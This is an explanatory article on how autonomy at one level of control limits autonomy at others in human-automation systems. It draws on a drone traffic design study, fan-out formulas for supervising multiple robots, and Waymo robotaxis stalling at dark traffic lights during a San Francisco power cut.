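# How autonomy at one level of control limits autonomy at other levels in human-automation systems

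## Levels of control and kinds of autonomy

In a human-automation system, people and machines share control of a process. Road vehicles, air traffic, railways and nuclear power plants all work this way to some degree. The people and machines often make different kinds of decision. For example, a driver on a motorway may choose the destination while the car steers to stay in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

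When a person or machine is free to decide at one level of control, that can reduce the freedom of people or machines at higher or lower levels. Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, based this argument on a design study of drones over cities, but the same question comes up wherever people share a process with automation.

### The six control levels

A control level describes how abstract a decision is. Turning one aircraft is a low-level decision, and working out what kind of situation has arisen is a high-level one. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) proposed a six-step scale called Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control (LACC) in their *Framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*. The bottom two steps concern how people and machines carry something out, the middle two what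 they do, and the top two why they do it.

The examples in the table come from en-route air traffic control, which guides aircraft between airports. They follow *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), which calls level 5 "goals" instead of "effects".

| Level | Group | Subject of the decision | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | Why | What kind of situation this is | Recognising that two aircraft are in conflict |
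| 5. Effects | Why | Which goals the activity serves | Getting a flight to a particular place at a particular time |
| 4. Values | What | How well the activity achieves its goals, and which goal comes first | Putting safety ahead of efficiency |
| 3. Generic | What | Reusable plans and procedures | The procedure for taking over an aircraft from a neighbouring sector |
| 2. Implementation | How | Fitting a plan to the case at hand | Setting a turn for one aircraft, given its weight and turning radius |
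| 1. Physical | How | The state of single objects and direct action on them | Reading an aircraft's altitude, or speaking to its pilot by radio |

Neighbouring levels are easy to confuse. Level 3 differs from level 2 in whether someone can settle the matter in advance. A controller knows the procedure for accepting an aircraft before the shift begins, but learns how tightly a particular aircraft can turn, and what lies along its route, only once it is on the screen. Level 5 covers the choice of goals, such as safety and efficiency, while level 4 covers how well the traffic meets those goals and which goal yields when they conflict.

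The top level of control is the frame, an understanding of what kind of situation this is. The frame determines which goals and actions come to mind. Lundberg and Johansson give the example of a fire. Firefighters usually see it as something to contain and put out, but someone else might see it as a natural process to leave alone or a danger to run from. Each view brings its own goals and plans, often before anyone has consciously chosen between the views.

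People move up and down these levels quickly. Lundberg and Johansson used a notation they call the Score to trace a landing clearance in a control tower simulator. The controller read the aircraft's position and call sign off the radar (level 1) and concluded that it was ready to land (level 6). The controller next checked the wind against the plan for the landing (level 3), then looked along the runway to see whether it was clear (level 2). The controller then judged that the aircraft could land (level 6) and told the pilot. All of the information reached the controller at level 1, while the decisions were made at levels 2, 3 and 6. Because the equipment displayed only objects and their status, the controller had to rely on skill and training to get from that information to the decisions.

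### Where the scale comes from

Lundberg and Johansson assembled the scale from three older models of how people control complex processes. The first is Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes a technical system in layers, usually five, from its physical parts up to its overall purpose. An analyst can use it to trace how the condition of one component affects the system's ability to serve that purpose. The model suits processes that equipment keeps within limits, such as those in an industrial plant.

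Erik Hollnagel and David Woods's extended control model describes how a person keeps a process on course through constant correction, on four levels: tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting. A cyclist trying to overtake another rider has to notice when the bicycle is about to go out of control, which is part of tracking. Knowing that the road has become slippery is part of regulating, one level up, because it affects what speed to aim for.

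The third source is research on situation awareness, a person's up-to-date grasp of what is going on. Researchers distinguish between seeing objects and cues, understanding what matters about them, and knowing what is happening overall.

Lundberg and Johansson compared the three models and found that their levels were quite similar. They split Hollnagel and Woods's targeting level into choosing goals (effects) and trading them off (values), and split each layer of situation awareness in the same way. They also added a sixth level, framing, which neither the abstraction hierarchy nor the extended control model includes. They called the splits tentative, and when they published, nobody had yet used the framework throughout a complete design project.

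The exact number of levels is therefore a convention, and another analyst might reasonably use five or seven. The argument about autonomy requires only that some decisions are more abstract than others, and that decisions at different levels compete for the same resources or set conditions for each other.

### Strategic, tactical and operational driving

Research on driving uses a coarser scale. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driver's effort into three kinds. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines Levels 0 to 5 of driving automation, still uses this division. Operational effort means split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration, such as those that keep a car in its lane. Tactical effort means manoeuvring in traffic, including selecting a speed, changing lanes and deciding whether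 to overtake. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route.

This scale matches LACC only roughly. Operational driving is mostly at level 1. Tactical driving covers levels 2 and 3, since overtaking is a reusable plan that the driver has to fit to a particular gap in the traffic. Strategic driving includes both weighing a fast route against a cheap one, at level 4, and choosing a destination, at level 5. Michon's division has no separate place for frames. If a passenger develops chest pains, for example, realising that a shopping trip has become an emergency is a decision at level 6, and the new destination follows from it.

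SAE International defines the "dynamic driving task", the part of driving that its automation levels describe, as the operational and tactical functions only. This excludes strategic decisions, such as where the vehicle should go. Regulators draw much the same line. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* explains that manufacturers will have to show that their systems can safely perform all tactical and operational tasks.

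SAE International points out that software in a driverless taxi or delivery fleet may also choose the timing, routes and even destinations, rather than leaving them to a passenger. The fleet's dispatcher then defines only the purposes those choices serve.

### Control level and level of automation

The level of automation is how much of a given task the machine does. Despite its name, "Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control" does not describe a scale of this kind. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale of automation in 1978, running from fully manual to fully automatic work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency now uses three main levels. At the lowest, automation gathers, analyses and presents information. At the next, people collaborate with it or delegate to it, which means handing it a task, plan or goal within stated limits. At the highest, it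 works autonomously, with or without a person monitoring.

Control level identifies which decision is being made, and level of automation describes how much of it the machine handles. Lane keeping can be highly automated even though it is at the bottom of the LACC scale, while a decision higher on the scale can be left to a person. Lundberg and Johansson describe a prototype for drone traffic in which the machine calculates congestion over a city and shows it on a heat map, but a human operator decides how much congestion is acceptable, which is a trade-off at level 4.

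Two tasks at the same control level can also call for different levels of automation. In the 2025 study of en-route control, air traffic controllers in Sweden helped to design a digital assistant that would look for shorter routes. They were content to let it check by itself whether a route avoided restricted airspace, but they wanted to check for conflicts with other aircraft themselves, even though both checks belong to level 2. The researchers suggest that the controllers may have trusted one of the underlying software tools more than the other, or may have been more cautious because the conflict check serves safety and the airspace check serves efficiency. The study had only a handful of participants in one workshop, so it could not determine which explanation was correct. The result shows why designers need to treat control level and level of automation as two dimensions, which they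 can lay out as a matrix.

SAE International's Levels 0 to 5 blur the distinction, because the number rises for several reasons. At Level 1 the automation handles either the steering or the speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At Level 3 it also takes on the tactical part of driving, so it makes decisions at a higher level of control. From Level 3 to Level 5 the level of control stays the same, but the systems differ in whether a person must take over when something fails and whether they work only under certain conditions. Passengers in a Level 5 car might still make every strategic decision.

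A single number for the level of automation is of little use in a control room. Lundberg and Johansson note that older models tended to assume one automated system with one level, but operators today often work with several systems that automate different things and may not communicate with each other.

### Human and machine autonomy

Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius define human autonomy as "the freedom to reason without constraints from authority and preconceptions". By that definition alone, a person would be fully autonomous even if none of their decisions were ever carried out. Lundberg and colleagues also discuss mandates, abilities and the means to act, so their argument fits better with a fuller definition of human autonomy as a person's freedom to reason and decide at a given control level, with the means to carry the decision out. Machine autonomy is an automated system's ability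 and permission to decide at a given control level without asking a person.

Some scholars object to calling machines autonomous because autonomy, in the Kantian tradition, involves moral self-government and accountability, which machines lack. SAE International also advises against the term "autonomous". Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, is more relaxed about the term, since anyone who cites Kant to correct engineers could be corrected in turn by someone citing the older, political meaning in Herodotus. Gransche recommends keeping the meanings separate, so that nobody draws conclusions about one from another. Calling a drone autonomous at level 1 then means only that it steers itself, and implies nothing about responsibility or rights.

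The ability to decide, the permission to decide and the ability to have a decision carried out are separate. In a car with Level 3 automation, the person in the driver's seat must take over on request. If that person has fallen asleep, SAE International still counts them as holding that role. They have permission to decide and a steering wheel in front of them, but they cannot decide anything. A traffic controller may have the ability to decide without the permission. The controller may understand that fewer deliveries would make a district quieter, but the local government has the authority to choose between noise and deliveries.

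How an operator can carry out a decision depends on action points, the places and moments at which the operator can affect the process or the automation. In Lundberg and Johansson's example, an operator wants to use a lever to change the balance between two goals, a decision at level 4. If the lever sets that balance directly, one movement is enough. If it only sets the speed of a single moving object, the operator has to work out which objects to slow down and by how much, then adjust them one by one. Passengers in some driverless vehicles have even less control, since they can stop the vehicle with an emergency lever but cannot drive it.

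### Four ways in which one level limits another

A person's freedom at a low level of control can limit that person's freedom at higher levels. Lundberg and colleagues argue that if air traffic controllers could steer every drone over a city, they would have neither the time nor the mental capacity to plan ahead or reconsider the situation. They would still be allowed to plan, but steering would take up the attention they need to do it. By the same reasoning, taking the steering away from controllers can increase their overall autonomy if planning matters more to them.

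A machine's freedom at a low level can also limit a person at a higher level, because the machine can carry out only the options its designers provided. If the designers of a drone traffic system assumed that drones would fly freely and left out fixed corridors, a controller who sees the need for a corridor cannot create one. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that such a system also limits what people imagine doing, since controllers who work with free flight every day may never think of corridors. This psychological claim is harder to test than the claim about missing options.

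Decisions at high levels limit people below them mainly by withdrawing permission. Once a controller has authorised a flight plan, the drone operating company has to follow it, and if urban planners set a goal of less noise, the company may have to deliver less efficiently. Any rule that has an effect restricts someone by definition, so researchers need evidence of how much freedom a given rule removes and whether the people under it keep enough to deal with events that its makers did not foresee.

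Decisions at higher levels limit machines too. An operator can draw a geofence, a boundary in the airspace that some or all drones may not cross, and the drones' software must plan around it. In the prototype with the heat map, the operator sets a limit on congestion and the traffic management system responds by letting fewer drones take off. The drones that fly still steer themselves and avoid each other, so they keep their autonomy at level 1, while the operator's decision at level 4 determines how many are in the air.

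## The drone traffic study that set out the argument

The argument that freedom at one level of control can limit freedom at another came from a design project. Lundberg and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden wanted to know how people could manage dense drone traffic over a city. They expected delivery services, air taxis, television crews and the police to share the airspace, with drones flying themselves and software authorising their routes. They had to work out which decisions should stay with a human controller.

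### Two workshops and a simulator

Four people took part in the first workshop. Three worked in air traffic control, and of these, two were also airport managers and one worked with drone issues. The fourth worked with incident management and airport equipment, and flew drones and model planes as a hobby. The researchers showed the group a drone traffic simulator, in which the participants drew geofences and watched how the traffic changed. The group then discussed what might go wrong and how a controller could deal with it.

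The researchers identified 19 problem situations from the recordings. Some arose in regular traffic, with delivery drones, drone taxis and conventional aircraft in the same airspace. Others came from disturbances such as noise, bad weather and rogue drones, from scheduled events such as football matches, or from unscheduled ones such as fires.

The simulator already divided authority among the delivery services, the drones and the controller. The services plan their own flights and ask the traffic management system for permission. Drones steer themselves and dodge each other at close range. The controller can add, move or remove geofences and change flight levels, and the services then have to renegotiate their plans. The controller cannot give orders to individual drones. Lundberg and colleagues also assumed from the start that drones should fly freely, with as few rules as possible.

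The researchers then wrote five scenarios, two about managing traffic in flight and three about planning the airspace beforehand. They listed the likely advantages and drawbacks of each design alternative and chose one scenario for closer study. That scenario follows Sam, a fictional controller, through an afternoon and evening. Sam closes the airspace around a hospital when an ambulance helicopter approaches, separates the drones of two delivery companies that keep crossing paths, and reserves the airspace over a football stadium for a television company's drones.

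Five people with air traffic control experience went through this scenario in a second workshop, held by video because of the pandemic. They asked which drones should have priority and who would decide, and found that nobody had settled on a principle. They also asked where a drone should crash if it failed. They doubted that a controller would always have time to react, and concluded that when there was too little time, the system would have to automate the task or the controller would have to delegate it.

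The participants knew what controllers need in ordinary air traffic, but they had no experience with the job in the scenario because traffic of that kind did not exist.

### "The Computer in Brussels"

In the first workshop, the participants kept mentioning "the Computer in Brussels", their phrase for centralised, automated processes that they have to follow and cannot influence. The phrase alludes to the city from which a real system manages the flow of air traffic across Europe. Lundberg and colleagues took it as an example of people giving up autonomy to automation, and then used it as the name for the traffic management system in their own scenario.

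The name suits both sides of their argument, because the imagined computer spares controllers the work of steering drones, but controllers may also have to obey it without being able to question it. For every task they left to a person, Lundberg and colleagues asked whether the computer could do it too.

They saw a risk in answering yes each time. Once designers accept that the problem is conflicts between drones, they can keep improving how the software resolves them and hand it more and more of the work. In the extreme case, no person is left who can ask whether conflicts were the right problem to solve. To regain some of that freedom, people would need to see how the software makes its decisions and have new action points for changing them.

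Companies have since automated some of the work that Sam does by hand. In sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), the delivery company Flytrex announced that it was sharing airspace with other operators on nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month, which an automated service coordinates. Software can therefore routinely keep drones from different delivery services apart. Whether people can still change the goals behind that coordination depends on how the companies and regulators set it up.

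### Three minutes and 23 seconds on the Score

To follow a controller's decisions from moment to moment, the researchers played part of Sam's scenario in the simulator and recorded it in the Score, a notation that Lundberg and Johansson had introduced a year earlier. A Score resembles a line of sheet music, with six horizontal lines, one for each control level, and time running from left to right. Each dot marks a perception point, where the operator takes in information, a decision point or an action point. The analyst chooses the line according to what the information, decision or action is about, so moving a slider that sets the acceptable congestion for a whole city goes on level 4.

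In the original scenario, the two delivery companies' drones are already getting in each other's way when Sam steps in. The researchers moved the task earlier, to after the authorities have approved the two services but before any drones take off. The operator could then use the simulator to find the conflicts in advance.

The operator begins the episode already valuing an efficient airspace with few conflicts. After 13 seconds the operator adds both planned services to the map. Their routes cross, so the operator suspects a conflict, which is a decision about what kind of situation this is (level 6). The operator then checks each service's speed, altitude and number of drones per minute (level 3). Both services use the same altitudes, which strengthens the suspicion but does not confirm it.

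The operator starts the simulated traffic and, just after the one-minute mark, fast-forwards to see it fully developed. Orange crosses mark the conflicts. Around each company's hub, drones crowd each other as they take off and land, and the other company's drones could fly straight through them. At 1:33 the operator makes three decisions at nearly the same time: the situation is a conflict between services over the hubs (level 6), the goal is to have no such conflicts (level 5), and there are enough crossing routes to justify stepping in (level 4).

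At 1:47 the operator puts a geofence around each hub that only that company's drones may enter (level 3), then fits the two geofences to their locations (level 2). In another fast-forward, the drones still conflict between the hubs. The operator now remembers that both services use the same altitudes and, at 2:40, moves one of them to different flight levels (level 2). The conflicts disappear. The operator runs the traffic forward once more to check for new ones and, at 3:23, decides that the services are safely apart (level 6).

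The operator had noticed the shared altitudes at 0:47 but did nothing about them for almost two minutes. Until then, the operator treated the situation as a problem at the hubs, and the altitudes became important only after that problem was dealt with.

The published timeline contains 15 perception points, ten decision points and six action points. Every perception and action is on level 2 or 3, while every decision is on level 4, 5 or 6. The simulator displayed routes, drones and conflicts, but did not show how efficient the airspace was or how many conflicts were acceptable, so the operator had to judge this from the crosses on the map. In the earlier prototype with the heat map, the operator could see and set the level of congestion directly at level 4.

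The Score clearly shows what the operator did, but the evidence behind it is thin. The researchers played the episode themselves, after already running it and several variations. Their time of 3 minutes and 23 seconds shows that someone who knows the simulator and the problem can finish the task quickly, but it doesn't measure how long a working controller would need or how many such tasks a controller could handle in an hour. The researchers also placed the dots themselves and report no check on whether other analysts would have put them on the same lines.

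### The ambulance helicopter

In Sam's scenario, an ambulance helicopter is on its way to a hospital. Sam hears it on the radio and sets up a temporary geofence around the landing site. Because drone traffic is heavy, Sam also sends the drones around the hospital clockwise on the lower flight level and anticlockwise on the upper one.

In the second workshop, one participant raised a harder case, in which the helicopter approaches at low altitude and may land somewhere other than the helipad. A geofence around the hospital would then be in the wrong place. The group discussed a geofence that moves with the helicopter, a temporary one that stays still, and a "tube", which is a corridor the controller reserves for one aircraft.

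Geofences suit a system in which drones fly freely. Such a system may not offer tubes, which belong to a design in which aircraft follow fixed routes. A controller's freedom to rethink the situation is of little use if the controller cannot turn the new idea into a plan and then into aircraft movements.

The workshop offers little support for the further claim that such a system also limits what people imagine. The participants had just watched a simulation of free flight, yet they still discussed tubes. The idea may have come partly from the scenario, which mentioned landing zones that could work like vertical tubes, and from conventional air traffic control, which all of them knew. Years of daily work with free flight might narrow a controller's imagination far more than one demonstration, but the study did not examine this.

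Even with a tube, drones need time to get out of the way, whether a person or the software gives the order. A controller who leaves it to the software to clear the area may also lose the chance to make exceptions, for example for a police drone that needs to stay.

Helicopters and drones now share low airspace, and the industry has not agreed on how to keep them apart. According to Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges*, the drone company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagree about how much to rely on plans made before take-off and how much on adjustments in flight. Any system that relies mainly on advance plans cannot easily handle an ambulance helicopter that changes its landing site.

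### The argument level by level

Lundberg and colleagues argue that people and machines can each have freedom at some levels and lack it at others, and that people also restrict each other. They reject the idea that a system has either human autonomy or autonomous machines that take it away. The table shows what freedom means at each level in the drone case and what limits it.

| Level | Freedom at this level | Limits in the drone case |
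|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | Seeing the situation in a new way and acting on it | The designers' view of the problem shapes the system. A map of routes and conflicts makes it hard to think about crowds or noise on the ground. |
| 5. Effects | Choosing the goals | Only some people have the mandate to set goals, and they are accountable for setting goals that others can meet. |
| 4. Values | Deciding which goal yields to which | The controller, the drone company or the software could make the trade-off. All of them need an agreed way to measure things such as noise and risk. |
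| 3. Generic | Making plans and changing them | One controller has to keep up with hundreds of drones and may have no time to replan when a helicopter appears. |
| 2. Implementation | Fitting a plan to the situation | The software has to let the controller see and adjust what it is doing, and the drones have to be able to comply at short notice. |
| 1. Physical | Steering a drone, even against the rules | Pilots depend on their skill and on the controls they have. The design gives controllers no steering at all. |

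In this design, controllers work mostly on levels 2 and 3, and rules restrict them on levels 4 to 6. Someone who plans traffic for the whole city might care most about levels 4 and 5.

More freedom at the top is not always better for the person. Lundberg and colleagues describe a pilot who enjoys flying and is good at it. If the pilot can only steer and the automation decides everything else, the automation largely controls the pilot. If the automation works only at level 4, for example by showing the pilot how much noise the flight is causing, the pilot can still decide how to plan and carry out the flight.

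The levels also depend on each other over time. The researchers point out that a cleaner, simpler map would help a controller resolve conflicts faster but make it harder to notice that something other than conflicts deserves attention. An improvement at the lower levels can therefore reduce freedom at level 6.

### Limited attention and missing options

Lundberg and colleagues state outright that autonomy at a lower level can prevent autonomy at higher levels, and they attribute this to limited human attention. Nobody in the study tried to steer the drones one by one. The researchers assumed there would be too many for that, partly because controllers can handle only a small number of conventional aircraft at once.

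Their claim about the missing tube rests on a separate mechanism. If the software doesn't support tubes, a controller cannot create one, even with ample time and attention. Automating more of the steering frees the controller's attention but doesn't supply missing options. It may even leave more options missing, because the controller then depends more on what the software can carry out. The remedy is to give the controller more building blocks, or a way to make new ones. One of the unpublished scenarios included a "super user" who would build reusable traffic components and try out new ways of structuring the airspace.

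The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test the attention claim by varying how much detailed work controllers do and measuring how well they plan. To test the claim about missing options, they can list the plans experienced controllers come up with and check how many the software can carry out.

The controller encounters the missing tube at a low level, as something the software cannot provide. The software cannot provide it because designers decided earlier, at level 6, that drone traffic means free flight. The example therefore only partly fits the idea that lower levels limit higher ones. Lundberg and colleagues describe the restriction in terms of the earlier decision, as a view of the problem that limits new views later.

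Timing also affects attention. A controller who acts only once drones are in the air has few options and little time to reconsider. Software that handles the live traffic lets the controller plan earlier, which Lundberg and colleagues count as a gain in autonomy. The workshop participants liked being able to schedule geofences in advance, but they pointed out that ordinary air traffic never runs exactly on time, so someone always has to replan.

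### How far the study tested the argument

Lundberg and colleagues rate the fidelity of the simulation as medium and that of the scenarios as low. Controllers in the workshops found the events realistic. The researchers did not test the design in the field, and they say they do not yet know how well the results carry over to practice.

Because the researchers used the six levels to sort the workshop material, structure the scenarios and interpret the outcome, their analysis had little chance of revealing whether the levels are a poor way to describe the work. It does illustrate how freedom can differ from one level to another. The researchers fairly describe the case as material for developing the concept of autonomy.

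Later work has moved closer to practice but has not tested the argument itself. Researchers have developed the simulator platform since 2016 in projects with LFV, Sweden's air navigation service. It has also been used to plan and manage real drone traffic, according to its project page, *UTM City*. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg applied a similar division of work to conventional aircraft. In their concept, the automation resolves conflicts between aircraft, while the controller makes plans and sets goals. Such automation did not exist, so they scripted the aircraft's movements in the simulator.

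### Does automating the steering increase human autonomy?

Lundberg and colleagues conclude that automating the steering of drones can make controllers freer, provided that they use their time to plan and regulate the traffic. They compare two versions of a future job. No controller today steers hundreds of drones, and conventional aircraft have pilots, so no controller would give up steering in exchange for planning. The controllers in the design are freer than hypothetical controllers who have to steer everything, but the comparison doesn't show whether they are freer than today's controllers. The complaints about the Computer in Brussels suggest that some of today's controllers would want to know who sets the rules.

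The answer also depends on how autonomy is defined. Lundberg and colleagues define it in terms of the freedom to reason, and reasoning takes time, so relieving controllers of steering helps. But authority and preconceptions still constrain controllers when they have more time. The operator in the episode starts from the organisation's wish for an efficient airspace, and the researchers acknowledge that this value limits which actions seem appropriate. By the researchers' own definition, then, controllers gain freedom to plan, but only within a view of the problem that other people have chosen.

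Other definitions of autonomy lead to different judgments of the same technology. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, distinguish three kinds of autonomy that matter in road traffic. The first is control over driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. People lose this when the car drives itself, so preserving it calls for cars in which the driver keeps part of the control. The second is the freedom to pursue a good life through mobility. For people who cannot drive because of a disability, only a highly automated car provides this. The third is a say in transport policy, which neither kind of car guarantees.

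A driver can care about both the drive and the destination, so automating the driving brings a loss as well as a gain. Controllers probably lose less when they cannot steer a delivery drone. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue that some restrictions on autonomy matter more than others. They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who considers having to stop at a red light hardly a violation at all, but interference with a person's religion a serious one. By that standard, the loss of steering is minor if controllers keep their say in more important decisions.

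Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold that people are fully autonomous only if they exercise their capacity to decide. This makes the conclusion about drone traffic harder to support. A controller who has time to plan but approves whatever the software proposes is not using the opportunity to decide. To show an increase in autonomy, researchers would have to observe what controllers do with the time automation frees up.

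Whether a system increases autonomy also depends on whose autonomy is counted. *Automating Autonomy* (Boro, Lucchini and Lagos, 2025) discusses smart electricity meters, which give some households more control over their energy use. But a household forced to install one loses a choice and takes on the energy company's goal of using less power. In drone traffic, a controller who gains the freedom to close airspace or set flight levels takes some freedom away from the delivery companies. People who live under the routes may gain or lose, depending on whether the controller's plans account for noise.

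Lundberg and colleagues accept that people who choose the levels at which they want to be free limit what others can choose, so the design of autonomous systems is, in their words, "inherently a question of power". In their own project, they treated controllers as the primary stakeholders, drone companies and local government as secondary, and citizens as tertiary, although they held workshops with some of the other groups in related studies.

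Power also includes deciding which questions are open for discussion. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall a case from the social scientist David Collingridge, in which planners asked citizens where a new road should go but not whether they needed one. Similarly, the controllers in the drone workshops could argue about geofences, tubes and priorities, but heavy drone traffic in the city was a fixed part of the scenario.

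## How detailed human control uses up the time for planning

Lundberg and colleagues argued that controllers who had to steer every drone would have no attention left for planning, but they did not measure how much attention steering takes. Researchers who study how people supervise robots have worked on measuring this since the early 2000s.

A machine that can run by itself for a while eventually needs a person to notice a problem, work out what is wrong and give an instruction. It then runs by itself until the next problem. A person controlling one machine has long breaks between these interventions. Each additional machine takes up part of those breaks, and the person has to think about the traffic as a whole in the time that remains.

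### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can effectively run at once. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. For identical robots that work independently, the formula is:

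**fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

The ratio gives the number of other robots that can run unattended while the person deals with one, and the 1 is the robot receiving attention.

Suppose each drone over a city needs 6 seconds of a controller's attention every minute. Its interaction time is 6 seconds and its neglect time is 54 seconds, so the fan-out is 54 / 6 + 1 = 10.

| Drones | Attention they need per minute | Time left for planning |
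|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 48 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 60 seconds | None |

Fan-out is therefore the number of drones at which a controller has no time left to plan. If a company assigns each controller that many, nobody has time to think about the traffic as a whole.

The 12 seconds a minute left over with eight drones are less useful than they seem, because they can be split into short breaks. If the drones need attention at even intervals, one needs it every 7.5 seconds, and the operator gets eight breaks of 1.5 seconds each. At 12 seconds a minute, the work that took 3 minutes and 23 seconds in the drone traffic study's simulator episode would take about 17 minutes, even if the operator lost no time resuming it after each interruption.

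The 6 seconds per drone would probably also rise as drones were added. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning that plan into commands. Thinking usually takes more of this time than pressing buttons. With more robots, the person has to search longer for the one that most needs help and remember more about what each was doing. If the time per drone rose to 7.5 seconds, eight drones would fill the whole minute.

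The person spends some of this time planning, but only for a single robot. They are fitting a plan to the current case (level 2 of the six control levels) and have no time to revise the general plan (level 3) or reconsider which goal comes first (level 4).

Neglect time also depends on the surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The same robot needs help more often where the trees are closer together. Distrust also shortens neglect time, because people who doubt a robot step in before it requests help.

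Greater machine autonomy usually helps, but other design choices can cancel the benefit. A robot that reasons for itself might run unattended for a long time, but if the user has to write its instructions in formal logic, each interaction could take so long that the user has less free time than before. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time (how long it can be left unattended), because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot gets less done.

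### What waiting and queues do to the estimate

The basic formula assumes that robots take turns, but in practice several may need help at once. If three drones in the example do, the second waits 6 seconds and the third 12, and meanwhile they may be hovering, drifting or flying towards something.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to the formula. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. Both go into the bottom half of the fraction:

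**fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each drone in the example waits an average of 6 seconds each time, the result falls from 10 to 54 / 12 + 1 = 5.5. Cummings and Mitchell stress that even this figure is an upper limit and does not predict how many vehicles someone could handle. They also cite earlier studies in which people's performance dropped markedly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, a controller reaches 70 per cent with seven drones.

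In an experiment to measure how long the waits are, 12 people supervised four simulated military drones. Nine of the 12 had some experience as pilots, but none had operated real drones. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to their targets. The operators monitored them, changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the simulator, armed and fired the weapons. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

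The researchers compared four kinds of support, with three people using each. One group had a table of times and targets, and another had the same information as a graphical timeline. A third group's timeline also highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to relieve them. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

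Adding the measured waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, depending on the support, and by 36 per cent even when the drones fired by themselves. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, including 72 per cent of it in the busier session. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues.

The time taken up by detailed control does not fully explain the long unnoticed waits. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was not working on anything else, so these operators had time to act but did not realise they needed to. A controller could likewise have free time and still fail to see that the traffic needs a new plan.

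The group that received planning advice had the opposite problem. In the busier session, these operators fixated on the busy periods that the computer predicted and spent so much attention trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing. Long queues built up late in the session. With only three people in the group, one or two unusual operators could have produced much of this effect, and the researchers warn against generalising from so small a sample. But the result fits the broader argument that levels of control compete for attention, and it suggests that planning can also take attention away from controlling individual drones.

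### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, or stopped in the middle of junctions while other cars swerved around them.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request help from a person. At a dark traffic light, a car should behave as it would at a four-way stop. If its software is not confident that it can go, the car sends a request for confirmation to a remote assistant and waits for the answer. The assistant decides only about that crossing and does not steer. Such a decision is at level 2 of the control scale and normally takes little time.

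News reports blamed a backlog of these requests, and Waymo gave the same explanation. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the power cut caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission gives a timeline of the incident. Some signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the assistants took longer to reply. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

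Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The total also counts stops, not cars, but in a summary the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the area.

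The cars that did get stuck still caused the city serious problems. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and at least three directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

People outside Waymo can calculate the fan-out of its assistants only roughly. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff helped their self-driving vehicles, all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. These figures are from two months after the power cut.

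That is about 43 cars per assistant. If a typical request took 30 seconds, which is only a guess, the assistants could keep up as long as each car asked for help no more than about once every 21 minutes. If every car began to ask every five minutes, one assistant could serve only ten. Not every car is on the road at once, so the real margin on a normal day is wider. But the number of cars an assistant can serve can fall sharply without any change in the cars or the staff. The dark traffic lights had the same effect as more trees in the path of Olsen and Goodrich's robot.

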